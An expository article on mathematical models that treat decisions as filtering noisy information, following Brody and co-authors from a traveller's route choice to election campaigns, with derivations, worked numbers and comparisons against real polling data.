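# Modelling Decisions as the Filtering of Noisy Information

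## Treating the correct choice as an unknown to be estimated

In probability theory and engineering, filtering means estimating a hidden quantity from observations mixed with random error. Engineers developed it during and after the Second World War and used it to aim guns, track satellites and steer spacecraft. Since the 2000s the mathematician Dorje Brody and several co-authors have used the same mathematics to describe how people make decisions. In their model, the hidden quantity is the option that is in fact best, and the noisy observations are everything a person reads, hears or half remembers about the options. The person updates their belief by the rules of probability and acts on whatever belief they hold when the time to act arrives.

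Brody and his co-authors make assumptions about the information that reaches people and derive the fluctuations in belief from those assumptions. Older models of opinion or market prices usually assume a random pattern for the fluctuating quantity itself, such as a poll percentage or a share price.

*How to model fake news* (Brody and Meier, 2018) gives the simplest case, in which a traveller must decide whether to cross a city by bus or by underground. The walk to the bus stop may be shorter, but the traffic may be heavy. The underground avoids the traffic, but a signal failure may delay it. To add times to the example, suppose that the traveller is going home at six in the evening and starts following the news at eight in the morning.

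Brody and Meier write X for the correct choice, with X = 0 if the bus will turn out better and X = 1 if the underground will. In probability theory, X is a random variable, a rule that attaches numbers to outcomes of chance. In *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, Brody (2022) suspects that the need to assign numbers in this way is one reason why so few people had applied signal processing to behaviour. He compares it to tossing a coin, where the "average toss" means nothing until somebody scores heads as 1 and tails as 0, after which the average for a fair coin is 0.5. He argues that scoring rumours and news bulletins as numbers is no more abstract. X is a fact about the city at six o'clock, whereas the traveller's leanings are an estimate of X that may be wrong.

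From experience, the traveller initially assigns probability p to the bus being better and 1 − p to the underground being better. These are the prior probabilities, or the prior.

### One message

Before turning to a whole day of news, take a single message. Brody writes it as

ξ = X + ε

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is what the traveller receives and ε is noise. The noise may come from an honest mistake by whoever wrote the message, from speculation, or from the traveller's own misreading. Brody assumes that it is independent of X and averages zero. He also assumes that it follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation ν that measures its typical size. His reason for the bell curve is that many small rumours and errors add up, and he credits the law of large numbers; the result that actually produces the bell shape is its relative, the central limit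 theorem. Either way the argument needs the contributions to be largely independent of one another. Rumours that people copy from each other do not average out in the same way, so this is one of the places where the model idealises.

The traveller now has two unknowns, X and ε, and one known, ξ, so X cannot be recovered exactly. But the traveller can compare explanations. In Brody's example the noise has standard deviation 0.2 and the message is 0.73. Either the bus is better and the noise happened to be 0.73, or the underground is better and the noise happened to be −0.27. The first error is more than three and a half standard deviations from zero and the second is about one and a third, so on the bell curve the smaller error is roughly 314 times as likely.

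Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a belief. In its most convenient form it states that the odds after the message equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of how likely the message was under each option. With an even prior the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 314 to 1 for the underground. Brody's formula for the posterior, the probability after the message, is

P(X = 0 | ξ) = p / [p + (1 − p) exp((ξ − ½)/ν²)]

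and with p = 0.5, ν = 0.2 and ξ = 0.73 it comes to about 0.0032. The traveller should be 99.68% sure of the underground.

Messages above ξ = ½, halfway between the two possible values of X, favour the underground, and messages below it favour the bus. How strongly they do so depends on the noise. If ν were 1 instead of 0.2, a reading of 0.73 would lower the probability of the bus only from 50% to 44%. The prior also matters, but less when the message is clear. With ν = 0.2, a traveller who began 95% sure of the bus would end up about 94% sure of the underground after the same reading.

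### A steady flow of reports

Real news does not come as one number. A colleague complains about a signal failure, the radio mentions a delay on the bus route, and so it goes on through the day. Brody and Meier replace the single message with a running total, the information process:

ξ(t) = σXt + B(t)

The signal, σXt, grows in proportion to time at the information-flow rate σ, so reliable knowledge accumulates steadily. The noise, B(t), is now a Brownian motion, a continuous random movement whose change over any interval of length Δ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance Δ, independently of its changes over non-overlapping intervals. The path of ξ wanders around zero if the bus is better, and around a line that climbs with slope σ if the underground is better. The traveller sees one path and has to judge which of the two lines it belongs to.

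The filter, the rule that turns the observed path into probabilities, follows from Bayes' rule and some algebra. Each option i has a number xᵢ and a prior probability pᵢ.

Cut the time from 0 to t into many short steps, each of length Δ, and let d stand for the amount by which ξ changes during a step. If the correct choice is xᵢ, then d is normal with mean σxᵢΔ and variance Δ. The likelihood of one such change is therefore proportional to

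exp(−(d − σxᵢΔ)² / 2Δ).

Given X, changes over separate steps are independent, so the likelihood of the entire path is the product of these terms, and their exponents add. Expanding the square splits each step's exponent into three parts, −d²/2Δ, σxᵢd and −½σ²xᵢ²Δ.

The piece −d²/2Δ does not involve xᵢ. It is the same whichever option is correct, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total. The pieces σxᵢd add up over all the steps to σxᵢξ(t), because the changes in ξ add up to ξ itself. The pieces ½σ²xᵢ²Δ add up to ½σ²xᵢ²t. What remains is

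P(X = xᵢ | everything heard up to t) = pᵢ exp(σxᵢξ(t) − ½σ²xᵢ²t) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(σxⱼξ(t) − ½σ²xⱼ²t).

The step length Δ has dropped out, so the steps can be as short as one likes. For the traveller, with X equal to 0 or 1, the probability that the underground is better becomes

π(t) = (1 − p) exp(σξ(t) − ½σ²t) / [p + (1 − p) exp(σξ(t) − ½σ²t)].

Brody and Meier's traveller takes the bus if, at the moment of departure, π(t) is below one half.

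The answer depends only on the current time and the latest value of ξ, not on the path ξ has taken since eight o'clock. A traveller who heard alarming reports about the underground at nine and reassuring ones at noon therefore holds the same belief at one o'clock as a traveller who heard them in the opposite order, provided that they started with the same prior and their reports add up to the same total. Anyone who gives first impressions extra weight departs from the filter in this respect.

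Brody (2019), in *Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation*, reaches the same conclusion by another road. He argues that ξ has no memory: the chance of where it goes next depends on where it is and not on how it got there. He adds that ξ(t)/(σt) tends to X as time goes on, since the signal grows like t while the noise grows only like √t. (One line of his proof weights the options by their prior probabilities where the posterior ones belong; the result stands all the same, as the cancellation above shows.)

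A filter is tractable if it needs only a few running numbers, however long the history behind them. *The Stochastic Filtering Problem* (Crisan, 2014), a short history of the field, reports a general consensus that such filters "are the exceptions and not the rule". For most hidden quantities, the observer has to keep updating an entire probability distribution that no finite list of numbers can summarise. The traveller needs only a few numbers because X takes a few fixed values and the noise is Brownian. Some of the model's simplifications can be dropped without losing this tractability. Brody and Meier point out that the rate σ may vary in time, as it would in an election campaign, and that noise with sudden jumps can replace the Brownian kind.

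### How long it takes to be right

The posterior looks forbidding, but its logarithm is almost trivial. Take the probability of the underground, divide it by the probability of the bus, and take the logarithm of the ratio. This is the log-odds, L(t). It is zero when the traveller is undecided, positive when the underground leads and negative when the bus leads. From the formula for π(t),

L(t) = L(0) + σξ(t) − ½σ²t.

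On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add. The last term pulls belief towards the bus even if ξ does not move, because ξ ought to climb if the underground is better, so a flat path is evidence for the bus. For a traveller with an even prior, the underground is more likely to be the better choice whenever ξ(t) exceeds σt/2, which is the continuous version of the threshold at one half.

Now put in what ξ really is. If the underground is better, then ξ(t) = σt + B(t), and

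L(t) = L(0) + ½σ²t + σB(t).

If the bus is better, then ξ(t) = B(t), and the middle term becomes −½σ²t. Whichever option is better, the log-odds drift towards it at the rate σ²/2 and fluctuate around that drift with variance σ² per unit of time.

We can calculate the probability that the current favourite is the right choice. Suppose the underground is better and the prior was even, so that L(0) = 0. The favourite is right if L(t) is positive, which happens when B(t) exceeds −½σt. Since B(t) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √t, the probability is N(σ√t/2), where N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, the probability is the same if the bus is better. With σ = 1 and time in hours, the results are as follows.

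| Hours of listening | Chance that the favourite is right | Median belief in the better option | Hours needed if the noise doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 62% | 4 |
| 4 | 84% | 88% | 16 |
| 10 | 94% | 99% | 40 |

By six in the evening, after ten hours, half of all travellers in this position would be more than 99% sure of the right option, and about 6% would still favour the wrong one. These figures are consistent with the simulations in Brody's 2022 paper. He fixed X = 1, started from an even prior with σ = 1, and simulated four paths of belief. The paths differed early on, but he reports that they would typically settle on the correct option at around t = 10.

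Someone who filters information perfectly can also end up confidently mistaken. After four hours, nearly 2% of travellers are more than 90% sure of the wrong option. Their reasoning is sound and their confidence is justified, since only about 4% of all the travellers who are more than 90% sure at that hour are wrong. They happened to hear misleading information, and they have no way to tell that they are among the 4%.

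The right-hand column of the table follows from a scaling argument. Suppose that the traveller hears ξ(t) = σXt + 2B(t), with the noise doubled, and knows it. Dividing the whole process by 2 loses no information and gives a flow with ordinary noise and rate σ/2. Every probability in the table depends on σ and t only through σ²t, so halving σ quadruples the time needed to reach the same reliability. The signal grows in proportion to t, but the noise grows only in proportion to √t. Brody gives the general rule that the time needed for a reasonable inference is proportional to σ⁻², where "reasonable" means that the variance of X has fallen by more than half. The scaling holds only if the traveller knows about the extra noise. One who does not will read too much into each report, because their model of the information is misspecified, meaning wrong in a way they do not allow for.

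With more than two options, the same algebra assumes that some pairs are easier to tell apart than others, which is hidden when there is only one pair. The log-odds between the correct option xᵢ and a rival xⱼ drift towards the truth at ½σ²(xᵢ − xⱼ)², so the speed depends on the gap between their numbers. If the traveller adds a taxi and labels the three options 1, 2 and 3, options 1 and 3 become distinguishable four times faster than options 1 and 2, only because of the labelling. Numbers on a line suit a quantity like the size of a dividend. For things with no natural order, such as modes of transport or political candidates, a modeller would do better to give each consideration its own information process, as Brody and Meier do for each issue in the more detailed of their two election models.

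### Why belief moves only on surprise

Much of what one reads in a newspaper is not new. Brody remarks on this in his 2019 paper, and the filter contains an exact version of the remark. Let X̂(t) be the traveller's current best estimate of X. With options numbered 0 and 1 it equals π(t), the probability of the underground. Over the next short interval dt the traveller expects ξ to rise by σX̂(t)dt. Whatever it does beyond that is a surprise:

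dW = dξ − σX̂(t)dt.

W, the running total of these surprises, is the innovations process, and each piece of it is an innovation: the part of a new observation that the decision maker did not already expect. By applying the rules of stochastic calculus to the posterior, Brody shows that belief in option i changes according to

dπᵢ = σ(xᵢ − X̂)πᵢ dW.

For the traveller this simplifies to dπ = σπ(1 − π)dW. The right-hand side has no other term, so a report that the traveller fully expected leaves π unchanged.

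Suppose that at noon the traveller is 80% sure of the underground, with σ = 1. Over the next six minutes (a tenth of an hour), ξ should rise by about 0.08. If it rises by 0.30, the surprise is 0.22 and belief rises to just under 84%. If it falls by 0.14, the surprise is −0.22 and belief falls to just under 77%. The factor π(1 − π) determines how much a given surprise changes the belief. It is largest, at 0.25, when the traveller is undecided, and about 25 times smaller at 99% certainty.

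It follows that no one who reasons this way can forecast the direction of their own next change of mind. The traveller's best forecast of the next movement in ξ is σX̂dt. The innovation is what remains after subtracting that forecast, so its expected value is zero; otherwise a better forecast would exist. Subtracting a smooth quantity doesn't change the jitter of ξ, so the variance of W grows at rate 1. By a theorem of Paul Lévy's, a continuous process with these two properties must be a Brownian motion, so over a very short interval the traveller's belief is as likely to go up as down. Brody gives this proof for a fixed X, and Ramon van Handel's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Filtering, Stability, and Robustness*, gives it for very general hidden signals, including moving ones.

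W and the noise B are both Brownian motions, but they are different processes. The traveller can calculate W from what they have heard and what they believed at the time, but can never calculate B without knowing X. Every surprise combines noise with the traveller's own error in estimating X, and nobody can separate the two when it arrives.

The claim needs more careful wording when information arrives in lumps. Suppose the traveller, 80% sure of the underground, is about to ask a colleague who is right three times out of four. The colleague will recommend the underground with probability 0.65, raising the traveller's belief to about 92%, or the bus with probability 0.35, lowering it to about 57%. The direction is predictable in the sense that a rise is more likely than a fall. But the possible fall is nearly twice as large as the possible rise, and the probability-weighted average of the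 two outcomes is still 80%. The same is true of continuous news over a long period. A traveller at 80% who could listen forever would end up certain of the underground with probability 0.8 and certain of the bus with probability 0.2.

Someone who expects to favour the bus by this evening should favour it now, because that expectation is evidence they have not yet taken into account.

### From gunnery to voters

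The mathematics is much older than its application to travellers. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft fire. He described his method of extracting a signal from noise in a classified report in early 1942, which was published as a book in 1949. The traveller's filter meets the three requirements that, according to Crisan, Wiener set for an estimate: it uses only data received so far, it makes the average squared error as small as possible, and it is available at any moment.

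Wiener (1950) also thought about society in these terms, proposing in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that "society can only be understood through a study of the messages" and of the means of communication that belong to it. Brody and Meier quote the passage as the philosophy behind their work.

In the early 1960s Rudolf Kalman and Richard Bucy solved the filtering problem for a hidden quantity that moves by linear rules with normally distributed disturbances, and NASA used their solution on the Apollo missions. In 1965 William Wonham treated a hidden signal that jumps at random between a finite number of values. The traveller's problem is Wonham's without the jumps, since setting the jump rates to zero in his equation, as presented in *Filtering, Stability, and Robustness*, gives the equation for dπᵢ above. In 1968 Thomas Kailath made innovations the basis for deriving such filters.

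The move from engineering to behaviour began in finance. In *Information-Based Asset Pricing* (2007, first version December 2005), Brody, Hughston and Macrina objected that standard models of share prices take the flow of market information as given, without explaining its source. They modelled that flow explicitly as true information about a future payment plus independent noise, and derived the price as the estimate that the market forms. The 2018 model of a traveller and the later models of voters grew out of this work.

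Brody and Meier note that their use of filtering is unusual. Engineers use a filter to estimate where an aircraft is, whereas Brody and Meier use one to model a person who is, in effect, running a filter, so that they can describe how that person's estimate will move. The model is therefore only as good as the assumption that people do run something like a filter, which Brody and Meier present as an opinion. They cite work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, among others, suggesting that people do not follow Bayes' rule, and a 1995 study by El-Gamal and Grether suggesting that the rule is nevertheless the dominant influence. They think it reasonable to suppose that people, given a prior, intuitively follow the rule when they process signals. Brody adds that people catch a ball without consciously solving Newton's equations, but concedes that broader judgements may be different. He also cites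 a proposal that the brain draws samples instead of calculating probabilities. None of this is a measurement of how travellers choose a bus, so the filter is best read as a benchmark for what a traveller could conclude from the available information.

The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to social problems. He declined in *Cybernetics* (1948) because the statistics of society come in runs that are far too short. He wrote that pooling figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process gains little, and concluded that the human sciences are "very poor testing-grounds for a new mathematical technique". The filter partly avoids this objection, since it derives behaviour from assumptions about information and does not need long records. But the objection still applies to estimating σ, the information-flow rate, because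 a traveller on one particular day, or a country holding one particular election, provides only a short record.

### A signal without a sender

An engineer new to this model is likely to object that nobody is transmitting X. In a communication channel, a sender knows the message and noise corrupts it on the way. The traveller has no such sender, because at eight in the morning nobody knows which route will be better at six. According to Brody, this is why communication theorists long avoided studying behaviour.

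Brody and Meier acknowledge that there are often "receivers but no senders of the signal". They argue that X still exists, and that people act on their best estimate of it from the partial information they have. Brody's 2022 paper gives a financial example. Nobody knows next year's return on an investment, so nobody can send it, but the return will have some value, which will be known at the end of the year. In the meantime, the market as a whole acts as an abstract channel.

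Mathematically, this reply is sufficient. The derivation above does not involve a sender. It uses the prior and the probability of each path of ξ given each value of X, so it applies to any process that is statistically related to X in the stated way. Common causes take the place of the sender. For example, roadworks that began at seven are already causing complaints at ten and will slow the buses at six.

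The reply is less satisfying about the specific form σXt. Because this term grows steadily without limit, it acts like a sender who knows the answer and keeps repeating it. ξ(t)/(σt) converges to X, so a traveller who listened for long enough would know for certain which route was going to be better. But some of the events that decide this may not have happened yet. If a signal fails at ten to six, no report from the morning could have included it, so a realistic flow of information would leave some uncertainty until the end. Brody suggests letting the information-flow rate fall to zero at some point if the truth never comes out, and using noise that dies away on a fixed date if it does. The constant rate is a convenience, and it is most misleading when the decisive events are still to come.

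The approach also assumes that X exists. This is hard to dispute for an investment, because both returns are published. A traveller who takes the bus can at least ask a colleague how the underground was. Voters are worse placed, as Brody acknowledges, since the losing candidate never gets to show what they would have done, and even the winner's merits may take years to appear. One can still assume that there is a fact about which candidate would have been better, and the calculations work under that assumption, but no later observation will confirm it, because the fact depends partly on what would have happened if the other candidate had won. The existence of X is more doubtful for some survey questions, because people's answers change with the order of the questions, and it is not obvious that there was ever a settled answer for the respondent to estimate.

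## An election campaign in which information arrives at a varying rate

A traveller who follows the news for ten hours can treat it as a steady flow. Voters cannot, because months may pass with little worth hearing before a televised debate tells them more in one evening than the whole summer did. Brody's 2019 model of an election therefore allows the information-flow rate σ to vary with time. Two candidates, Red and Blue, face each other on a fixed date T. The correct choice X equals 1 if Red is the better candidate and 0 if Blue is, and the electorate observes

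ξ(t) = X ∫₀ᵗ σ(s) ds + B(t),

where B(t) is Brownian noise, as it was for the traveller.

Today's poll is the prior. If 52% of people say they would vote for Red, Brody sets the probability that X = 1 to 0.52. Brody and Meier, who introduced this reading, describe a representative voter, an imaginary person whose uncertainty represents the disagreement among millions of voters. This voter's posterior changes as news arrives, and the model uses it as the poll value at any later date. People vote on day T according to the opinions they hold then, and nobody ever learns the value of X.

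### Weighting each report by its date

Deriving the filter takes only one change to the earlier argument. A short step of length Δ at time s, during which ξ changes by d, now adds σ(s)xᵢd − ½σ(s)²xᵢ²Δ to the exponent of the likelihood for option i. With a constant rate, σ came out of the sum as a common factor and only the total change in ξ remained. Now each d keeps the rate of its own moment, and the steps add up to xᵢM(t) − ½xᵢ²V(t), where

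M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ σ(s) dξ(s) and V(t) = ∫₀ᵗ σ(s)² ds.

The filter is therefore

P(X = xᵢ | everything heard up to t) = pᵢ exp(xᵢM(t) − ½xᵢ²V(t)) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(xⱼM(t) − ½xⱼ²V(t)).

(Brody gets there by changing the probability measure. One of his intermediate formulas has lost a factor X², but his final filter is this one.)

When σ varies, the current value of ξ is no longer enough to calculate the probability that Red is the better candidate, because it also matters when ξ changed. Suppose that σ is 0.2 in the first half of a year and 1.2 in the second, that the prior is even, and that ξ has risen by 0.5 by the end of the year. V is 0.74 regardless of when the rise came. If the whole rise came in the first half, M = 0.1 and the probability that Red is better is 43%. If it came in the second half, M = 0.6 and the probability is 56%. A rise in the first half is mostly noise, and a flat line in the second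 half counts against Red, since ξ would be expected to rise by about 0.6 in that half if Red were better.

The filter is still tractable. The voter has to update only M, because V follows from the calendar of rates, which the model treats as known. (An investor who doesn't know the rate has a harder problem.)

The same model covers noise that varies in size, provided that its size is known. Suppose that rumours multiply in the last month, so that voters observe a process ζ with dζ = σ(t)X dt + ν(t) dB. Dividing each change by ν(t) gives dξ = (σ(t)/ν(t))X dt + dB, which is the model above with rate σ/ν. This loses no information, since anyone who knows ν can reverse the division. Doubling the noise for a month is therefore equivalent to halving the rate for that month, and each change dζ in the raw reports gets the weight σ/ν².

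### The chance of winning

A campaign manager cares less about X than about the vote count on election day. If we treat the poll as a posterior, Red's vote share that day is π(T), and Red wins if π(T) exceeds one half, or equivalently if the log-odds L(T) are positive.

Let q be Red's share today, L₀ = ln(q/(1 − q)) the corresponding log-odds, and V the total of σ² between now and the election. As with the traveller, the log-odds drift towards the truth, so L(T) is normally distributed with variance V, and its mean is L₀ + ½V if Red is the better candidate and L₀ − ½V if Blue is. Weighting the two cases by their prior probabilities gives

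P(Red wins) = q N(d₊) + (1 − q) N(d₋), with d± = (L₀ ± ½V)/√V,

where N is the standard normal distribution function. Only the total V matters when one looks ahead from today. How the information is spread over the intervening months makes no difference.

*Mathematical Politics* (2025) gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% one year before the vote. With a constant information rate of σ = 0.2 and time in years, L₀ = 0.080 and V = 0.04, so d₊ = 0.50 and d₋ = 0.30. The candidate's probability of winning is then 0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.618, or about 66%. With σ = 1.2, V = 1.44 and the probability falls to 53%.

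| Time to the election | Red's chance at σ = 0.2 | Red's chance at σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 66% | 53% |
| Three months | 79% | 56% |
| One month | 92% | 59% |
| One week | 99.8% | 69% |

*Paper of Dorje Brody on election strategy*, from the University of Surrey, describes two easy cases. A candidate with 52% support would almost certainly win an election held today, but would intuitively have a chance nearer 52% in a vote a year away. The formula covers the cases in between. As σ shrinks to zero, voters stop changing their minds, and any lead becomes a certain victory. As σ grows, the electorate learns which candidate is better, and Red's chance of winning approaches q, the model's probability that Red is the better candidate.

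Brody notes that the formula is essentially the one Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 for the price of a stock option, a contract that pays out only if the share price ends above a set level. The former trader Nassim Taleb also applied option pricing to elections in *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2017). He argued that an election forecast should behave like the price of a bet, and that greater uncertainty should keep it close to 50% and make it vary less. He objected to the forecasts on the website FiveThirtyEight, in which Hillary Clinton's chance of winning varied between 55% and 85% during the last five months of the 2016 campaign.

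*Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (Clayton, 2019) showed that the second half of Taleb's claim is false. Higher volatility pulls the forecast for any given poll towards 50%, but it also makes the polls move further, and the two effects cancel. If a candidate's support follows a random walk that starts at the winning threshold, then halfway to the election the forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, whatever the volatility. Brody's model behaves almost the same way when σ is small, so a forecast that swings by thirty points while the polls hardly move may be consistent.

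### Silence for the leader, disclosure for the challenger

In the table, more information is bad for Red at every date. This holds for any leader. Write s for √V and differentiate the winning probability. Since d₊² − d₋² = 2L₀, the quantities qφ(d₊) and (1 − q)φ(d₋) are equal, φ being the normal density, and most of the expression cancels:

dP/ds = −2qφ(d₊)L₀/s².

The sign depends only on L₀. A candidate above 50% loses by every increase in information, and a candidate below 50% gains.

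True information can widen the range of possible results, but it cannot raise any candidate's expected share, because the average of the representative voter's possible future beliefs is today's belief. A candidate at 52% is certain to win if the final share lies between 51% and 53%, but has only a slightly better than even chance if it may lie anywhere between 30% and 74%. The challenger, at 48%, can win only if the range is wide enough to include shares above 50%.

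The effect also shrinks quickly as σ rises. For a leader at 52% a year out, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the chance of winning from 66% to 61%, while raising σ from 1.2 to 1.3 lowers it by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Brody measures how much the whole distribution of results shifts when σ changes, and similarly concludes that further spending on advertising achieves little where voters already hear a lot of reliable information.

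Brody assumes that a campaign has a limited total of ∫σ dt to use, and finds that extra disclosure has the most effect when the rate is already high. A challenger should therefore save everything for one burst, while a leader who has to disclose a given amount should spread it out. For example, a candidate at 48% has a 34% chance of winning if a total of 0.2 is spread evenly over the year, and a 45% chance if the same total is squeezed into a single month. This advice depends on the limit being on ∫σ dt. When independent sources report on the same X, their squared rates add, so twice as many independent reports in a month raise σ by a factor of only √2. If each report costs the same, the budget limits ∫σ² dt instead, and the release date doesn't matter.

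No candidate sets σ alone, since newspapers, rivals and neighbours all contribute. Brody and Yuasa (2023), in *Three candidate election strategy*, show that any number of sources can be merged into one information process. For two sources whose noises have correlation ρ, the merged rate satisfies

σ² = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/(1 − ρ²).

They conclude that a campaign which raises the rate of any one source raises the total. This is true if the sources' noise is independent, but it can be false if they share rumours. With ρ = 0.8 and σ₂ = 1, a first source with no signal gives σ² = 2.8, whereas one with σ₁ = 0.8 gives σ² = 1. The source with no signal is more useful because it repeats the rumours that distort the second, and a voter who knows this can subtract them.

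The advice to keep quiet relies on the model's assumption that σ does not depend on X, which means voters learn nothing from a candidate's silence. Real voters may reason that a leader with good news would publish it, and treat silence as evidence against the candidate. Brody also cautions that, for the representative voter, X stands for everything that makes one candidate preferable, and a campaign team may not be able to release or withhold information about something so abstract. He recommends a more detailed model for practical use.

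### Voters one at a time

The representative-voter model treats disagreement among voters as if it were doubt. Suppose that 47% of people are settled on Red, 43% are settled on Blue, and the other 10% are wavering and split evenly when a pollster presses them. The poll shows Red ahead by 52% to 48%, but no news can take Red below 47% or above 57%. In the representative-voter model, the same poll could in principle drift to 0% or 100%.

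Brody and Meier's second model starts from individual voters. Each candidate has a true position on each of K issues, such as taxation or the candidate's health or honesty. Voters learn about every position through a separate information process with its own noise, and they use the filter to estimate it. Each voter gives each issue a positive or negative weight, multiplies the estimates by these weights, adds up the results for each candidate, and votes for the one with the highest score. In this model a signal often does have a sender, since candidates know their own positions.

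Suppose that each candidate's position is +1 or −1 on three issues: liberal or conservative, healthy or ill, and good or bad character. Voters' current estimates are (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) for candidate A and (−0.4, 0, 0) for candidate B. A liberal who weights the issues (1, 1, 1) gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of −0.4. A conservative with weights (−1, 1, 0), who does not care about character, gives A −0.2 and B 0.4. If news then lowers the estimate of B's health to −0.8, the conservative's score for B drops to −0.4 and the conservative switches to A, while the liberal still prefers A. News that A is certainly a liberal would push the two voters' scores for A further apart, even though both learned the same fact and believed it equally.

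Brody and Meier simulated a million voters this way, drawing 55% of the weights from a distribution centred on the liberal's and 45% from one centred on the conservative's. Candidate A was liberal, healthy and of good character, and B was the opposite on all three. A won comfortably on average over 1,000 runs when nobody planted false reports. With full information, about 86% of these voters would choose A, and the rest would still prefer B because of their weights.

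The drawback of this version is the number of things to measure. Brody suggests taking the weights from public surveys. Brody and Meier note that large internet companies probably hold enough data to estimate them for each user, which they consider a heavy responsibility. In the model, every voter also receives the same news, although Brody and Meier mention a possible extension with separate information processes for groups with different reading habits.

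### Three candidates and the political spectrum

With three candidates, the numbers that label them affect the result, because the filter separates distant numbers faster than close ones. Brody and Yuasa use this effect by placing the candidates on a line from left to right and letting the gaps between the numbers represent political distance.

The main example is set one year before the vote, with a left candidate at 1 with 38% support, a centre candidate at 2 with 26%, and a right candidate at 3 with 36%. The candidate with the largest share wins. For small σ, the centre candidate's probability of winning is exactly zero, which is surprising because this candidate is only twelve points behind the leader.

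The reason lies in the one-dimensional evidence. Shift the labels to −1, 0 and 1, which changes nothing for the filter, and let y stand for M(T). The three shares on election day are then in the proportions

0.38 exp(−y − ½V) : 0.26 : 0.36 exp(y − ½V).

A large positive y helps the right and a large negative y helps the left. The centre does best when y is near zero, where it gains only because the factor exp(−½V) reduces both rivals' weights. For the centre to lead, y must exceed ln(0.38/0.26) − ½V and stay below ½V − ln(0.36/0.26). This is possible only if V is greater than ln(0.38 × 0.36/0.26²), about 0.70, so σ must be above 0.84. At σ = 0.25 the centre candidate cannot get more than 26.6% of the vote, whatever the news. At σ = 1 the centre candidate has an 8% chance of winning.

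The right candidate trails the left by two points and so benefits from some information, but not too much. The chance of winning is zero when σ is zero, 39% at σ = 0.1, 48% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1, and it tends to 36% as σ grows without limit. The chance falls at higher σ because plentiful information lets the centre candidate win when the centre is the best choice. In a two-candidate race, the chance of winning either always rises or always falls with σ.

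Suppose the right candidate moves from 3 to 3.9 on the spectrum and the others stay where they are. Voters can now tell the right candidate from the others more easily, which has much the same effect as a higher information rate. The right candidate's chance of winning rises from 39% to 42% at σ = 0.1 but falls from 44% to 38% at σ = 1. Brody and Yuasa therefore find that a right candidate can gain by becoming more extreme when noise dominates the campaign, but that the plan backfires if the candidate has misjudged the noise.

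As political advice, this leaves out the moderate voters a candidate could lose by moving. The candidate keeps 36% support after moving because a position in this model is only a label on a signal, so no moderate voter leaves over it. The centre candidate's disadvantage depends just as heavily on placing the candidates along a single ideological line. If voters also judged candidates on honesty, news could favour the centre candidate without first having to rule out both sides.

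### Against real polls

Brody does not fit the model to an actual election, and neither do Brody and Yuasa. Both papers propose estimating σ from the volatility of past polls, and Brody and Yuasa add that betting odds would give a second estimate, but the numbers in both papers' figures are illustrative. Brody and Meier report that their simulated polls resemble those of 2016, but this is weak evidence because many random processes confined between 0 and 100% would look similar. There seems to be no published comparison of the model with an established poll-based forecast. One can still check the model's assumptions against existing polling records.

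The size of σ can first be checked against past polling errors. Near 50%, the filter typically moves the vote share by about σ/4 over a year, which is 5 points for σ = 0.2. For σ = 1.2, where this approximation is less accurate, the exact figure is about 26 points. *The Timeline of Elections* (2015), a summary on the website of the American Journal of Political Science, reports that predictions of vote share from polls taken 200 days ahead had a typical error of 6 points in presidential elections and 4 in parliamentary ones. Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien found in *Election Forecasting* that the error was still 3.7 points for presidential and 3.1 for legislative elections on the day before the vote. Removing that last-day error leaves movement that corresponds to a σ of about 0.25 for presidential contests and 0.14 for parliamentary ones. These figures are probably a little low, since many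 of the parties stood well below 50%, where the same σ moves the share less.

Political Wire's *its too early for general election polls* (2019) quotes a FiveThirtyEight analysis of American presidential polls from 1944 to 2012. Polls taken about a year ahead missed the final margin by 11 points on average. This equals 5.5 points of vote share and suggests a σ close to 0.3. At that σ, a candidate with 52% has a 61% chance of winning. A σ of 0.2 is therefore realistic, and 1.2 is far too high for a typical national election. The rate clearly differs between contests, as the early polls in 2016 missed the margin by only about 3 points.

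If the poll is a posterior, today's share is the best forecast of the final share, and leads should neither grow nor shrink on average. This can be checked, whereas the claim that a 52% share is a 52% chance of being the correct choice cannot be checked directly, because nobody learns X. Jennings and colleagues used more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections to regress the vote on the polls for each day before the election. A coefficient of 1 would mean that leads carry over in full, and 0.5 that half of a lead disappears. They report that the coefficient in American presidential elections rises during the campaign, so early leads tend to shrink. RealClearPolling's *Do Early Polls Accurately Predict Election Results?* quotes Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien's finding that polls from the start of an American election year have "virtually no predictive power", partly because the parties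 have not yet chosen their candidates. Early polls seem to have improved since. According to Voter Study Group's *A More Decisive Electorate May Be Making Early Polls Better*, those taken 300 days before the 2016 vote were off by about four points.

The model also treats the poll as an exact reading of opinion, which is most misleading close to the election. With σ = 0.2, it gives a candidate at 52% a 99.8% chance of winning a week before the vote. Jennings and colleagues put the typical error of predictions from the final polls in American presidential elections at about 3 points. An error of that size would reduce the chance to roughly 75%, even if no voter changed their mind again. Clayton's objection to Taleb, that forecasters can only sample the true level of support while anyone can see a share price, also applies to Brody.

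Sampling error also inflates estimates of σ taken directly from changes in the polls. Suppose the true σ is 0.2 and a pollster questions 1,000 people every week. Opinion moves by about 0.7 points a week, but the difference between two such polls has a sampling error of 2.2 points. An analyst who treated all the movement in the polls as real would estimate σ at nearly 0.7, and would put the leader's chance a year out at 55% instead of 66%. *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (2024), an analysis of Poland's 2020 presidential election, deals with this problem by estimating the polling noise separately from the real changes in opinion.

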